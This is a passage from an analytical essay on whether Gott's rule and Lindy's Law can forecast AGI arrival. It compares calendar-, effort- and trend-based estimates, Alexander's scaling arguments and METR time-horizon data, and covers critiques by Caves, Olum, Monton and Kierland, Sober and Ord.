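where δ is a constant and φ measures how past progress affects present work. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make new ones easier, and if it is negative, they make them harder. Davidson takes φ to be below 1, since in the twentieth century the number of researchers rose exponentially while technology grew at a roughly constant rate. In that case A rises as total effort to the power 1/(1 − φ).

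Applying Gott's rule to A instead of effort multiplies every wait by 1 − φ. With φ at −1 and papers as the measure of effort, the median wait rises from 8 years to 16 and the 95% point from 36 years to 71. With φ at 0.5, the waits of 8 and 36 years are halved. If discoveries get harder in this way, the wait for AGI grows by a fixed factor but the hazard stays constant, so there is still no Lindy effect or median of seventy years.

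The forecast returns to seventy years only if returns to effort diminish much more steeply. If each doubling of effort yields the same amount of progress, and effort doubles at a steady pace, then progress is linear over time and Gott's rule gives the same answer whether it is applied to progress or to years. The calendar forecast therefore implicitly assumes that exponential growth in research effort produces only linear progress.

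### If the growth stops first

In another reply to Turchin's post, a commenter questioned what the 95% referred to and suggested reading it as a 95% chance that the exponential growth of human AI research would have stopped by 2035, whether through success or for some other reason.

If today's research is an ordinary sample of all the AI research there will ever be, the eventual total is unlikely to be vastly larger than the amount done so far, so growth is unlikely to continue for many more doublings. This doesn't show that AGI would be what ends the growth. To forecast AGI, Turchin also had to assume that growth continues until AGI arrives, and he stated that assumption.

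There are already reasons to expect slower growth in some inputs. Davidson thought the number of AI researchers would probably level off eventually. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year, contributing about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It expects runs to reach nine months by around 2027, after which making them longer would make little economic sense. The leading laboratories have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing. Once they hold most of it, Epoch AI argues, their growth will depend on how fast the world builds more, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

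If growth levels off, the far end of the forecast changes much more than the median. Suppose that yearly output of AI papers doubled every 8.2 years until the end of 2026 and then stayed constant. The median, which is the time needed to match all the work done so far, would rise from about 8 years to 12. A 95% chance of AGI requires nineteen times that much work, which would take 225 years instead of 36. The survival curve would then fall slowly, as it does under Gott's original rule, and the Lindy effect would return.

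### An ordinary moment among what?

Gott's argument requires your position to be ordinary, but the group in which it is ordinary can vary. Ord's example is that someone buying an album can reasonably regard the purchase as a random one among all the copies that will ever sell. An AI researcher might think of a year of their own work in the same way. Turchin pointed out that he was not an AI researcher, which made his step from researchers to observers less secure. The step is hard to make at all for training compute, because compute is counted in arithmetic operations and an observer is not one of them.

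The forecaster can avoid the question by using Ord's other derivation of the same curve, which needs no observer and assumes a process with a constant but unknown chance of ending. For effort, this means assuming that each paper, researcher-year or operation has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The choice of unit then depends on how AGI would come about, for instance whether a hundred small research groups are more likely to produce it than one very large training run. A forecaster cannot use Gott's rule to make that choice, because the rule works equally well for any quantity that accumulates.

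Ignorance also cannot justify applying the rule to every measure at once. If effort doubles every eight years, the rule gives an even chance of AGI within eight more years when applied to effort and within seventy when applied to calendar years, and both cannot be true. Davidson responded by giving years, researchers and compute roughly equal weight, which produced his central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He chose the weights by intuition and encouraged readers to enter their own.

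## The view that the rule applies to the trend of progress

The calendar and effort forecasts both start from how long researchers have failed to build AGI. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published two essays that count from more recent events. One applies Lindy's Law to the run of rapid progress in AI, which he dates from 2019. The other applies it to the wait for a breakthrough as large as the ones that led to today's language models. Both suggest that AGI within ten years is much more likely than the calendar forecast does.

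### Seven years of scaling

Alexander wrote *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* against people who answer every chart of AI progress by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, S-shaped curves that start like exponentials and then flatten. He agrees that nothing grows forever, but complains that forecasters tend to expect the flattening to start just when they make their forecasts. United Nations projections have repeatedly shown birth rates levelling off in countries where they kept falling. Official energy forecasts have been wrong in much the same way about the growth of solar power. He picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts succeed.

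He also describes a trend that did flatten, the airspeed record, which climbed through three or four generations of engine and stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had a strong enough reason to pay for the next one. He writes that a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted this, and that the best way to forecast any trend is to understand what drives it. He treats Lindy's Law as the default for people who lack that understanding.

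Alexander explains the default with two geysers. According to their signs, the first last erupted 100,000 years ago and the second ten minutes ago. Someone who knows nothing else about geysers should think an eruption in the next hour very unlikely at the first and quite likely at the second. Gott's rule gives probabilities of about one in 900 million for the first and 6 in 7 for the second. He concludes that the median time until a mysterious trend changes shape should equal the time since it last changed.

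By his account, AI's "scaling era", in which developers have improved models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data, began in about 2019. The trend is therefore seven years old, and he expects it to last "on average" another seven, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. The 22% is correct under Gott's rule, which gives 2/(7+2), but seven years is the median under that rule, not the average. Under Mandelbrot's version, in which the average remaining life equals the age, the trend would have a 40% chance of ending within two years and a median of just under three years left.

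Alexander assumes a Pareto distribution to get the 22%, and admits he doesn't know what that means for AI. He offers the figure to people who treat AI as a black box and distrust those who model it in detail. He challenges anyone who expects the trend to stop soon to produce a model of AI progress or explain why Lindy's Law shouldn't be their default. But a person who has no model and accepts the default must also accept an even chance that the trend ends by about 2033.

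In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He bases these dates on measured trends and on what he expects to drive or obstruct them, including a worldwide shortage of computing power from about 2028. A forecaster who expects that shortage to slow AI down has reason to put the chance of an early end to the trend of progress above 22%.

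### The Wharton forecast

Alexander's main warning against predicting a plateau concerns METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times experts on each task, mostly in software, and then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. METR found that the horizon had grown exponentially since 2019.

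In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted other curves to METR's data and argued that growth was no longer exponential. The simple sigmoid they fitted had already passed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow. The team also built a model that multiplies two sigmoids, one for the ability of the underlying language model and one for the gains from training it to reason. They put the first sigmoid's inflection point in November 2024 and the second's in June 2026. They expected progress to plateau without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

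Alexander reproduces a chart on which the next model METR tested falls far from the team's curve. According to Blockchain News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New Benchmark* (2026), METR announced on 20 February that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had put the previous version, Opus 4.5, at a little over five hours.

The result counts against the simple sigmoid, but it is less conclusive than Alexander suggests. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 6 to 98 hours, and the lower end is close to the central estimate for Opus 4.5. METR had also just enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228, partly because the old one had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. The team's two-part model gave nearly the same projections as METR's exponential until about July 2026, so a February result could not distinguish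 between them.

By July METR's task suite was no longer much use for the comparison, because METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on its current tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached that level by May. Epoch AI's broader index of capabilities kept rising at about its usual pace up to September 2026, which is some evidence that progress did not begin to plateau in the summer.

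The team repeated the claim in a later conference paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which aims to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast. They had already acknowledged that they tested their models only on the data used to fit them, and that those models had more adjustable parameters than METR's. A sigmoid can always fit a rising curve at least as well as an exponential because it has one more parameter, but data from before the bend provide very little information about where the ceiling is.

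Forecasts that did not assume a sigmoid also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher reported that her 14 January predictions about software engineering in 2026 already seemed much too conservative a month later.

### The wait for the next breakthrough

The Wharton team left open whether to expect another breakthrough as big as reasoning, and thought only knowledge of the field could answer this. In his other essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander tries to answer a similar question with Lindy's Law. He argues against the claim that AGI must be far away because large language models can't get there and researchers will need a new paradigm.

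Alexander asks how new the paradigm has to be. By his account, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun thinks AGI will need deep learning but not language models, so it would take a breakthrough as large as the transformer, the 2017 design those models use. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, wants to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander treats this as a breakthrough on the scale of modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010. The wait for the next breakthrough of the required size has therefore lasted nine years so far on LeCun's view and sixteen on Marcus's.

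| Breakthrough as large as | Age of the wait in 2026 | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |

Alexander gives the medians and rounds the 25% points to three and five years from now, and all four figures agree with Gott's rule. He omits the last column, which follows from the same rule. Someone who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough on the scale of deep learning can accept his whole argument and still see a 25% chance that AGI arrives after 2074.

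The rule suits these waits better than it suits the wait for AGI. Each begins with a success, as the White Sox drought did, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide when people started trying. But the forecaster still has to decide which successes count. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the training methods behind chatbots in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. If AGI needs only another advance as large as reasoning, the rule gives a median wait of two years.

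Alexander calls the Lindy estimate a "useful upper bound", because the number of researchers is growing fast and AI itself will soon speed up their work. Counting research effort instead of years supports him to some extent. If AI papers keep doubling about every eight years, the field will match its output since 2017 in about five years and its output since 2010 in under seven. But these estimates are also medians, not upper bounds. He also argues that even if later breakthroughs are harder to find, growth in the number of researchers usually keeps the time between advances about constant. On his list of advances, the gaps after 1967 are 43, seven, five and two years. The shrinking gaps favour early dates, though the latest advances may simply be smaller ones.

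A breakthrough is also not AGI in itself. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that delay to scaling up, which companies could now do quickly with the computing power they already own. A new paradigm might still fall short of AGI, as each earlier one on the list did.

The essay ends with an argument that weakens its own use of Lindy's Law. Alexander writes that the leading companies have no reason to risk a different approach as long as larger language models keep getting better. He expects that if scaling stalls, they will try the ideas they already have, and progress will resume after a few months of confusion. If he is right, the nine years since the transformer are weak evidence of how hard its successor is to find, because the companies that could develop one have had little need to.

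### The clash with the calendar estimate

The calendar rule gives AGI a 7/77 chance, or about 9%, of arriving within seven years of the end of 2026. Alexander's default gives the trend a 50% chance of lasting that long. Let q be the chance that AGI arrives within seven years if the trend does last. Then

P(AGI within 7 years) ≥ P(trend lasts 7 years) × q,

so 0.09 must be at least 0.5 × q, and q can be no more than about 18%. Any chance that AGI arrives even though the trend has ended, for instance through a new paradigm, makes the limit lower still.

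Whether 18% is believable depends on how capable models would be after seven more years of progress. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown tenfold a year since. At the slower rate, a 16-hour horizon would grow to about 35,000 hours in seven years, or about 17 years of full-time work. A forecaster who accepts both this projection and the 18% estimate has to think that a model able to complete half of all software projects of that size would still have at least an 82% chance of falling short of AGI.

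If q is 80%, for example, the calendar rule can hold only if the trend has at most an 11% chance of lasting seven years. Under Gott's rule, a trend has that chance when it is about eleven months old.

The conflict depends on how soon the trend would reach AGI. The table shows the highest chance of AGI, given that the trend continues, that both rules allow.

| Years from the end of 2026 | Chance that the trend lasts | Calendar chance of AGI | Highest compatible chance of AGI if the trend lasts |
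|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 58% | 6.7% | 11% |
| 7 | 50% | 9.1% | 18% |
| 10 | 41% | 12.5% | 30% |
| 14 | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| 22 | 24% | 24% | 99% |

The two chances are almost equal in the last row, at 22.1 years, which is the square root of 7 × 70. Someone who thinks the trend needs more than 22 years to produce AGI can use both rules without contradiction, but someone who expects it to take ten years has to choose between them.

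The trend estimate conflicts with the rule applied to calendar years, but the conflict nearly disappears when the rule is applied to effort, measured by the number of papers. With paper output doubling every 8.2 years, the rule then gives AGI a 45% chance of arriving within seven years, and q can be as high as 89%.

### When a trend begins and ends

The age of a trend depends on how it is described, because a trend is a description of a series of measurements, whereas a building or a species exists whether or not anyone measures it. Alexander calls his choice of 2019 as the starting year "sort of arbitrary", and he could have started with the transformer in 2017 or any other landmark on his list.

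| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Chance of lasting seven more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 11% | 70% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 18% | 56% |
| Scaling era, 2019 | 7 | 22% | 50% |
| Chatbots, 2022 | 4 | 33% | 36% |
| Reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 50% | 22% |

Across these rows, the highest value of q compatible with the calendar rule ranges from 13% to 41%, so the conflict remains in every row but is much milder at the bottom of the table. Forecasters also choose the start after seeing the data, usually where the curve begins to look impressive. That choice makes the trend younger than it might otherwise be, which shortens its predicted life.

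Alexander's own formula gives some support to the 2024 start, because it counts from the trend's last change of shape. If time horizons grew threefold a year before 2024 and have grown tenfold a year since, that last change was in 2024, and the rule gives an even chance of another by 2028. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecasts an earlier change, with slower growth returning in 2026 or 2027, because companies will by then be using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind the recent gains. Even so, the post treats the current pace as a sign that AGI is about three years away.

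A trend can also end by speeding up. Gott's rule gives a 50% chance of a change within seven years, but it can't divide that chance between faster and slower progress. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes a current dispute over which is more likely. The technologist Ramez Naam sees no acceleration yet and expects diminishing returns to research. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress has accelerated, but that each unit of it costs more than the last. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the company's recent acceleration. If the trend ends because AI speeds up its own development, AGI will arrive sooner than the old trend implied, and the calendar rule's estimate will be even further off.

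Nobody in this debate has shown that the lifetimes of exponential trends follow a Pareto distribution. Showing this would require a set of past trends, chosen without regard to how they ended, and a rule for deciding when each began and stopped. Until someone does this, the seven-year median rests on Gott's assumption that the observer sees the trend at an ordinary moment in its lifetime.

### When people notice a trend

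The assumption that we observe a trend at a random point in its life is doubtful when the trend attracts attention by growing. When a passer-by comes across a geyser has nothing to do with when it will erupt. But most people come across an exponential trend once it is large, and more people tend to watch as it grows. A typical observer therefore arrives late in the trend's life, much as most people hear of a fad near its peak. Gott's wedding guests, by contrast, observe a marriage at its start.

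Applying his rule to observers instead of years changes the estimate a lot. Suppose the number of people following AI has doubled every two years since 2019. Half of all the trend's observers so far would then have arrived in roughly the last two years. The trend's median remaining life falls from seven years to a little under two, and its chance of lasting seven more years falls from 50% to 8%. A chance that low no longer conflicts with the calendar rule.

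The two-year doubling is only an illustration. If the observers are AI researchers, and their number grows as fast as the count of papers, the median is a little over four years and the chance of seven more years is 36%. The correction shortens the forecast in both cases, but its size depends on whom the forecaster counts as an observer, and Gott's argument gives no way to decide that.

### Whether the trend leads to AGI

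Alexander's default concerns how long AI will keep improving, so it forecasts AGI only when combined with a further claim about where the improvement leads. Marcus disputes that claim in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He points out that METR's chart covers only software tasks, and that a 50% success rate is a low bar for work that has to be reliable. METR's chart for 80% success has the same general shape but much shorter horizons. He suspects that much of the recent gain came from conventional tools attached to the models, such as code interpreters, and may not carry over to fields where answers can't be checked automatically. A software engineer may oversee projects that take months or years, far longer than anything METR tests.

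*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study that refits METR's data, likewise treats the horizon as specific to the tasks used to measure it. The horizon is appealing because it expresses ability in units of human time, which anyone can understand. But those units also make it easy to read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do whatever a person can do in 16 hours, and the tests do not support that reading.

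In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander answers that current models are already intelligent enough for most knowledge work, and that their remaining weaknesses, such as poor awareness of their situation, seem to be improving about as fast as their time horizons, though he calls this second claim a subjective impression. The psychologist Steven Pinker later argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can be extended upwards, because any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass human intelligence.

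This reply shows that uneven abilities don't prevent general progress, but not that the weakest ones will reach human level within seven years, as AGI would require. A forecaster who thinks the weakest abilities lag far behind can accept Alexander's median for the trend and still keep q below 18%.

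## The view that age alone predicts nothing

The calendar, effort and trend forecasts all multiply the age of something to estimate how much longer it will last. In papers from 2000 and 2008, Caves denies that an age alone can justify this. He accepts Gott's rule as a true statement about things whose age you don't know. Once you learn the age, he argues, it only rules out lifetimes shorter than that age, and the rest of your forecast comes from what you already believed about how long such things last.

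### When the rule is true

Suppose that every year one shop opens that will last exactly ten years and another opens that will last exactly a hundred. After a century, 110 shops are open at any moment, ten of them short-lived and a hundred long-lived. If you pick one at random, it is equally likely to be in the first or second half of its life, whichever kind it is, so there is an even chance that it will stay open for at least as long as it already has. Gott's rule gives the correct probability here for every multiple of the shop's age, and it would do so for any other mixture of lifetimes.

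Now suppose the shop has its opening date over the door. If it is 60 years old, it must be long-lived and will close in 40 years. It has no chance of lasting another 60, but Gott's rule gives it 50%. If it is eight years old, it is equally likely to be either kind, because one of each opened eight years ago, and it will close in either two years or 92. It has a 50% chance of lasting at least another 24 years, but Gott's rule gives 25%. The rule is right over all 110 shops only because its errors for young shops and old ones cancel out.

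Caves gives a more extreme example, in which you know the total duration in advance. Kidnappers tell you that they will start a timer at some point in the next day, and that poison gas will fill your room thirty minutes later. They drug you, and you wake to find that the timer has been running for twenty minutes. Gott's rule gives you an even chance of at least another twenty minutes, but you know you have ten. If you couldn't see the timer, the rule would be correct, because you could be at any point in the half hour.

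Caves applies the same reasoning to the Berlin Wall. If Gott had not known when the Wall went up, he would have been right to think there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. But he knew that the East German government had built it in 1961, so he should have started with his prior beliefs about how long such a wall would stand and ruled out durations of less than eight years. Gott later came close to granting the point when he declined Caves's bet on six elderly dogs, saying that his rule applied to a random dog from the list.

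Forecasters who apply the rule to AGI know roughly when the wait began, so Caves's objection applies to them directly.

### Why Caves says that Gott counted wrongly

Gott also had a second derivation, which came from P. Buch, who had criticized Gott's article in a letter to *Nature*. It uses a prior, the set of probabilities you assign to possible durations before you take the age into account. To update a prior with Bayes' theorem, you multiply the probability of each duration by its likelihood, which is how probable the observed age would be if that duration were the true one, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

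Gott used a prior proportional to 1/T, where T is the total duration. This prior gives equal probability to each tenfold range, such as one to ten years, ten to a hundred and a hundred to a thousand. He also used 1/T for the likelihood, because if you come across something at a random time in its T-year life, the chance of catching it in any particular year is 1/T. Multiplying the two gives 1/T². Discarding durations shorter than the present age and rescaling then gives Gott's rule.

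Buch objected that the 1/T prior is not a proper probability distribution because its total is infinite. Caves sides with Gott on this point, because the probabilities add up properly once the age has ruled out the shorter durations. Caves objects instead that the prior and the likelihood describe different collections of things.

Half the shops that open are short-lived and half are long-lived, but among the shops open when you arrive, the long-lived kind outnumbers the short-lived by ten to one. The likelihoods, 1/10 for short-lived shops and 1/100 for long-lived ones, apply only to shops that are already open, so the right starting odds are ten to one in favor of long-lived. These odds exactly cancel the ratio of the likelihoods, so an eight-year-old shop is equally likely to be either kind. If you start from even odds instead, you wrongly conclude that it is ten times as likely to be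 short-lived.

If things start at random times, the chance of finding one in progress is proportional to its total duration T. This factor of T cancels the 1/T in the likelihood of its current age, leaving the original prior with durations shorter than that age removed.

Caves argues that Gott's rule can predict the future of something of known age only if the prior for its total duration T falls as 1/T². Under this prior, a duration between ten and a hundred years is ten times as likely as one between a hundred and a thousand. Caves shows that this is the only prior with no built-in time scale, meaning that multiplying the past and the future by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged.

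The median further wait for AGI depends heavily on the choice of prior and the way of counting. The table gives the median as of the end of 2026, 70 years into the wait.

| How the prior falls with total duration T | Median further wait, counting as Caves does | Median further wait, counting as Buch and Gott do |
|---|---|---|
| 1/T | none, unless the forecaster sets an upper limit | 70 years |
| 1/T² | 70 years | 29 years |
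| 1/T³ | 29 years | 18 years |

In the first row, Caves's method puts so much probability on very long durations that the median has no finite value. A forecaster can fix this by capping the wait, but the cap then determines the answer. With a cap of 10,000 years, the median further wait is about 770 years.

The extra factor of T also appears in work on the search for alien technology. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* assumes that the chance of a signal lasting L years falls as a power of L, between limits of one year and a billion years. If new signals appear at a steady rate, the chance of detecting one is proportional to L. The forecast then depends mostly on which power is assumed. If the chance falls as 1/L, a detected signal may well last hundreds of millions of years, but if it falls as 1/L³, there is a 95% chance that a detected signal lasts less than twenty years.

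### Olum's coin

The cosmologist Ken Olum made a similar argument about people in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, a response to the doomsday argument of Brandon Carter and John Leslie. Carter and Leslie reason that if trillions of people will eventually live, it would be very surprising to find yourself among the first 60 billion or so, and that you should therefore think it more likely that humanity will end soon.

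In one thought experiment, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and the philosopher Nick Bostrom start with even odds and reason that you were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails. They conclude that the chance of heads is 99%. Olum replies that you were a hundred times as likely to exist at all if the coin landed tails, which cancels the evidence from your room number and brings the odds back to even.

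Olum's reply depends on counting people who might have existed in the same way as people who do. He compares two experiments. In one, the experimenter fills the rooms from a large pool of volunteers, so being chosen is evidence of tails. In the other, she guarantees you a place whichever way the coin lands, so being chosen isn't evidence either way and your room number favours heads. He thinks creation resembles the first experiment, because nothing guaranteed that you would exist, but Leslie and Bostrom disagree.

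Olum's argument gives the same result as Caves's when applied to durations. Someone is more likely to come across a long-lasting thing than a short-lived one, and this offsets the evidence from the thing's age. A longer wait for AGI contains more years in which somebody could ask when the wait will end.

### The defence by Monton and Kierland

The philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland accept much of the criticism but argue that age is often informative. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, they describe a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two much like Alexander's, one of which has been erupting for ten minutes and the other for years. The visitor would not be surprised if the first stopped now, but would be astonished if the second did. Monton and Kierland conclude that the visitor should expect the second geyser to keep erupting for longer.

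Their main answer to Caves and Olum is that Gott's prior could describe only the geysers erupting now, rather than every geyser that ever erupts. It would then already allow for the greater chance of meeting a long-lived one. Caves's mathematics supports this, since a 1/T prior over things in progress is the same as a 1/T² prior over all things that ever begin, and both lead to Gott's rule. The two sides therefore disagree about which collection of things to assume ignorance about.

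Whether a geyser's age is evidence of how long it will erupt depends partly on how often new geysers start. Suppose you know that all the geysers in a park erupt for an hour, or else that they all erupt for many years, and you drive past one that started a few minutes ago. If the park always has about the same number erupting, you are much more likely to see one this young if eruptions last an hour, so Monton and Kierland take seeing it as evidence for the shorter duration. But if a new geyser starts every hour however long eruptions last, you are equally likely to see one this young in both cases, and its age is not evidence for either duration.

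Monton and Kierland point out that Caves needs an assumption too, that things start at random times. If everything of the relevant kind exists now, there is no factor of T to add and Gott's way of counting is right. The forecaster may also be more likely to come across a thing at one stage of its life than at another, which would change the likelihood. They note the irony of refuting Gott, whom critics accuse of reasoning without evidence, with another assumption made without evidence.

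There is only one wait for AGI, so a forecaster cannot count how many such waits begin each year or how many are in progress. A forecaster with no idea how long the wait should be could apply a 1/T prior either to waits in progress or to all the waits that ever begin, and has no reason to prefer one over the other. The first choice gives a median of seventy more years. The second, which Caves's method requires, gives no median.

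### Ignorance as a basis for a prior

Critics have also attacked the idea that ignorance alone can justify a prior. Steven Goodman objected in *Nature* in 1994 that if you know nothing about how many years something will last, you also know nothing about the square or square root of that number, yet spreading your belief evenly over each gives a different forecast. Gott replied that his principle was one of the sound ways of reasoning from ignorance. He defended the 1/T prior by arguing that any intelligent observer would agree to it and that its results match the Copernican principle. Monton and Kierland call the second argument circular when the Copernican argument itself is in doubt.

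They prefer an argument from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Suppose you think your forecast should be the same whether you arrived on Monday or Tuesday, and should keep the same numbers if you learn you misread "10 years" as "10 minutes". Jaynes proved that only the 1/T prior meets both requirements. This makes the prior reasonable for the geysers, since we assume the visitor knows nothing about them.

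The philosopher Elliott Sober rejects the assumption behind these estimates, that the present is a random moment in something's life. In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, he argues that this is a factual claim, which can be false. Shaking an urn well makes each ball equally likely to be drawn, but Sober sees no comparable process that assigns you a random date in the history of humanity.

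Sober also thinks we can test the assumption, because Gott's rule implies much more than a single 95% interval. For example, one in forty repressive regimes that have lasted fifty years should last more than another 1,950, and Sober bets that the true proportion is far lower. For species, he cites the biologist Leigh Van Valen's evidence that a genus or family is no more or less likely to die out as it gets older. He compares checking Gott's wide intervals to testing whether a coin is fair by seeing whether a hundred tosses give between 1 and 99 heads.

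Gott recommended his rule for cases without data. Sober expects most biologists to say that "in the absence of data, you should go out and get some." Monton and Kierland answer that data are sometimes unavailable, and that people may need a forecast before they can collect any. They also think it odd that Sober, knowing nothing about geysers, would have to be equally unsurprised by a geyser that stops after a few seconds and one that stops after a million years.

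They imagine Sober replying that, for all he knows, nearly every geyser lasts slightly more than a million years. They accept that this is possible but think the alternatives are more likely, which they admit is an intuition. They do not call Sober's agnosticism irrational. A forecaster who shares it would draw no conclusion about AGI from the seventy years, and would need other evidence to estimate when it will arrive.

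Some of the intuition may come from reasoning that Gott's calculation does not use. In discussing why the pyramids have outlasted the other ancient wonders, Gott wrote that things that have been around for a long time tend to stay around. Monton and Kierland suggest that this sounds right because we suppose the pyramids are sturdy, which explains both why they have lasted and why they are likely to keep lasting.

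If researchers have failed to build AGI for seventy years because the problem is extremely hard, the difficulty will probably last. But if they failed because computers were not powerful enough, the obstacle has been shrinking the whole time and may soon disappear. A forecast depends on which explanation is right, and we can't determine that from the seventy years alone because both explanations fit them.

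### How an unknown hazard leads to the same rule

Ord accepts Gott's Bayesian derivation, which he considers remarkable, and arrives at the same Pareto distribution. But he says the result depends heavily on knowing nothing beyond the thing's age. With any further information about the thing, or about how long similar things have lasted, the distribution will not generally be Pareto.

His other derivation of the rule assumes a constant but unknown hazard rate. It is a continuous version of the urn problem behind Laplace's rule of succession. You start by thinking every proportion of black balls is equally likely, then draw balls one at a time, putting each back. After n white balls in a row, the run has an even chance of lasting at least about n more draws. The longer the run lasts, the longer you should expect it to continue, even though the urn's contents never change.

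Long waits likewise count against high hazard rates. Suppose the annual chance of AGI arriving is either 10% or 1%, and the two seemed equally likely at the start. After ten years without AGI, the 1% rate is about two and a half times as likely as the 10% rate. After seventy years, it is about 545 times as likely. If every rate from zero to some high maximum was equally likely at first, the average rate after seventy years is about 1.4% a year, the same figure Gott's rule gives.

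This derivation does not involve a random observer, so the charge that Gott counted wrongly does not apply to it. Spreading belief evenly over hazard rates produces a prior that falls as 1/T² for long durations, the prior Caves says the rule requires. In his reply to Buch, Gott instead spread belief evenly over orders of magnitude, giving rates of 0.1% to 1% a year the same weight as rates of 1% to 10%. This produces a 1/T prior, so he needed another factor of 1/T from the likelihood to recover his rule.

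Choosing between these two ways of spreading belief is another case of Goodman's problem, because someone who knows nothing about the hazard rate of AGI also knows nothing about its logarithm.

A floor under the hazard rate makes the Lindy effect fade and can shorten the forecast a great deal. If you are certain that the chance of AGI is always at least 1% a year, the median further wait after seventy years is about 32 years instead of seventy, and it never exceeds 69 years however long we have already waited. A low ceiling lengthens the median further wait, to about 187 years if you are certain that the chance is constant and never above 1% a year.

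An unknown hazard is only one possible cause of the Lindy effect. Ord describes a model from Taleb in which a thing's health varies at random and the thing ends when its health falls below a minimum. The median remaining life is then three times the present age, which for AGI would mean a wait of 210 more years.

### An effect in the world or in our estimates

Ord distinguishes two kinds of Lindy effect. In the empirical kind, lifetimes themselves follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Many insects, frogs and grasses show this effect for much of their lives, because most die young and the survivors face lower risks. Researchers can confirm or refute it by recording lifetimes. The epistemic kind occurs in a forecaster's estimates of remaining lifetime, which grow with age because the forecaster is uncertain. Observation cannot refute this kind directly, so Ord thinks we should ask which combination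 of priors, models and evidence produces it.

If you know the true distribution of lifetimes, the two kinds of Lindy effect are the same. They can differ for AGI because there are no past waits for AGI to examine. A forecaster who says the wait has a Lindy effect is therefore describing their own uncertainty, unless they treat AGI as one of a wider class of unmet goals whose waits they can measure. A forecaster describing their own uncertainty could keep raising their estimate of the remaining wait even if AI research got easier every year.

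### Calibrated but inaccurate

Gott's rule has one guarantee that holds whatever the distribution of lifetimes. Suppose that on every birthday of a person who lives to eighty, somebody guesses that the person will live as many more years as they have lived so far. Every guess before the fortieth birthday is too low and every guess after it is too high. Guesses about any lifetime switch from too low to too high at its midpoint, so over a whole population half of them are too low and half are too high. Ord concludes that the estimate is always well calibrated, in the sense that its 50% chances come true half the time.

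A well-calibrated estimate can still be very wrong. If we guess throughout an eighty-year life that the person will live as long again as they already have, the guess is wrong by forty years on average. It is worst at the two ends of life, when it gives a newborn almost no time and an eighty-year-old another eighty years. In Caves's example, Gott's rule gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. A life table is just as well calibrated but far more accurate, because it uses what we know about human lifetimes. Ord shows that the rule's median is the most accurate estimate only when survival falls as 1/t.

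The guarantee also applies to the wait for AGI, but it doesn't support the forecast of seventy more years. Suppose AGI arrives in 2040, 84 years after the Dartmouth workshop. Every median the rule gave before 1998 would then have been too early, and every one after 1998 too late. If AGI arrived in 2100 or 3000, the medians would still split evenly between too early and too late, with a different middle year. The guarantee averages over all the moments at which someone could make a forecast, but a forecaster in 2026 is at only one of those moments and knows which it is.

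### If no time scale is known

Despite their arguments, Caves and the rule's defenders largely agree that the rule should give way to better information. Caves calls Gott's rule your best bet when you can't identify any time scale, meaning a length of time you have reason to think matters to how long the thing will last. Gott accepted that data on similar things should take precedence where they exist, though he did not always do this himself. For example, he applied the rule to his own lifespan, which a life table would predict better. Monton and Kierland think that in practice people often, and perhaps always, know more than the age, and should then start from a different prior. They also say that for most things we would rule out durations beyond some upper limit, which is already a time scale.

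They add that the rule can still hold approximately. Someone who knows only that no eruption lasts billions of years can use the rule for geysers that have been erupting for minutes or decades, because those ages are far below the limit. A short time scale can also stop mattering once something is old enough. Caves grants, for example, that a new magazine faces early dangers that an established one has survived.

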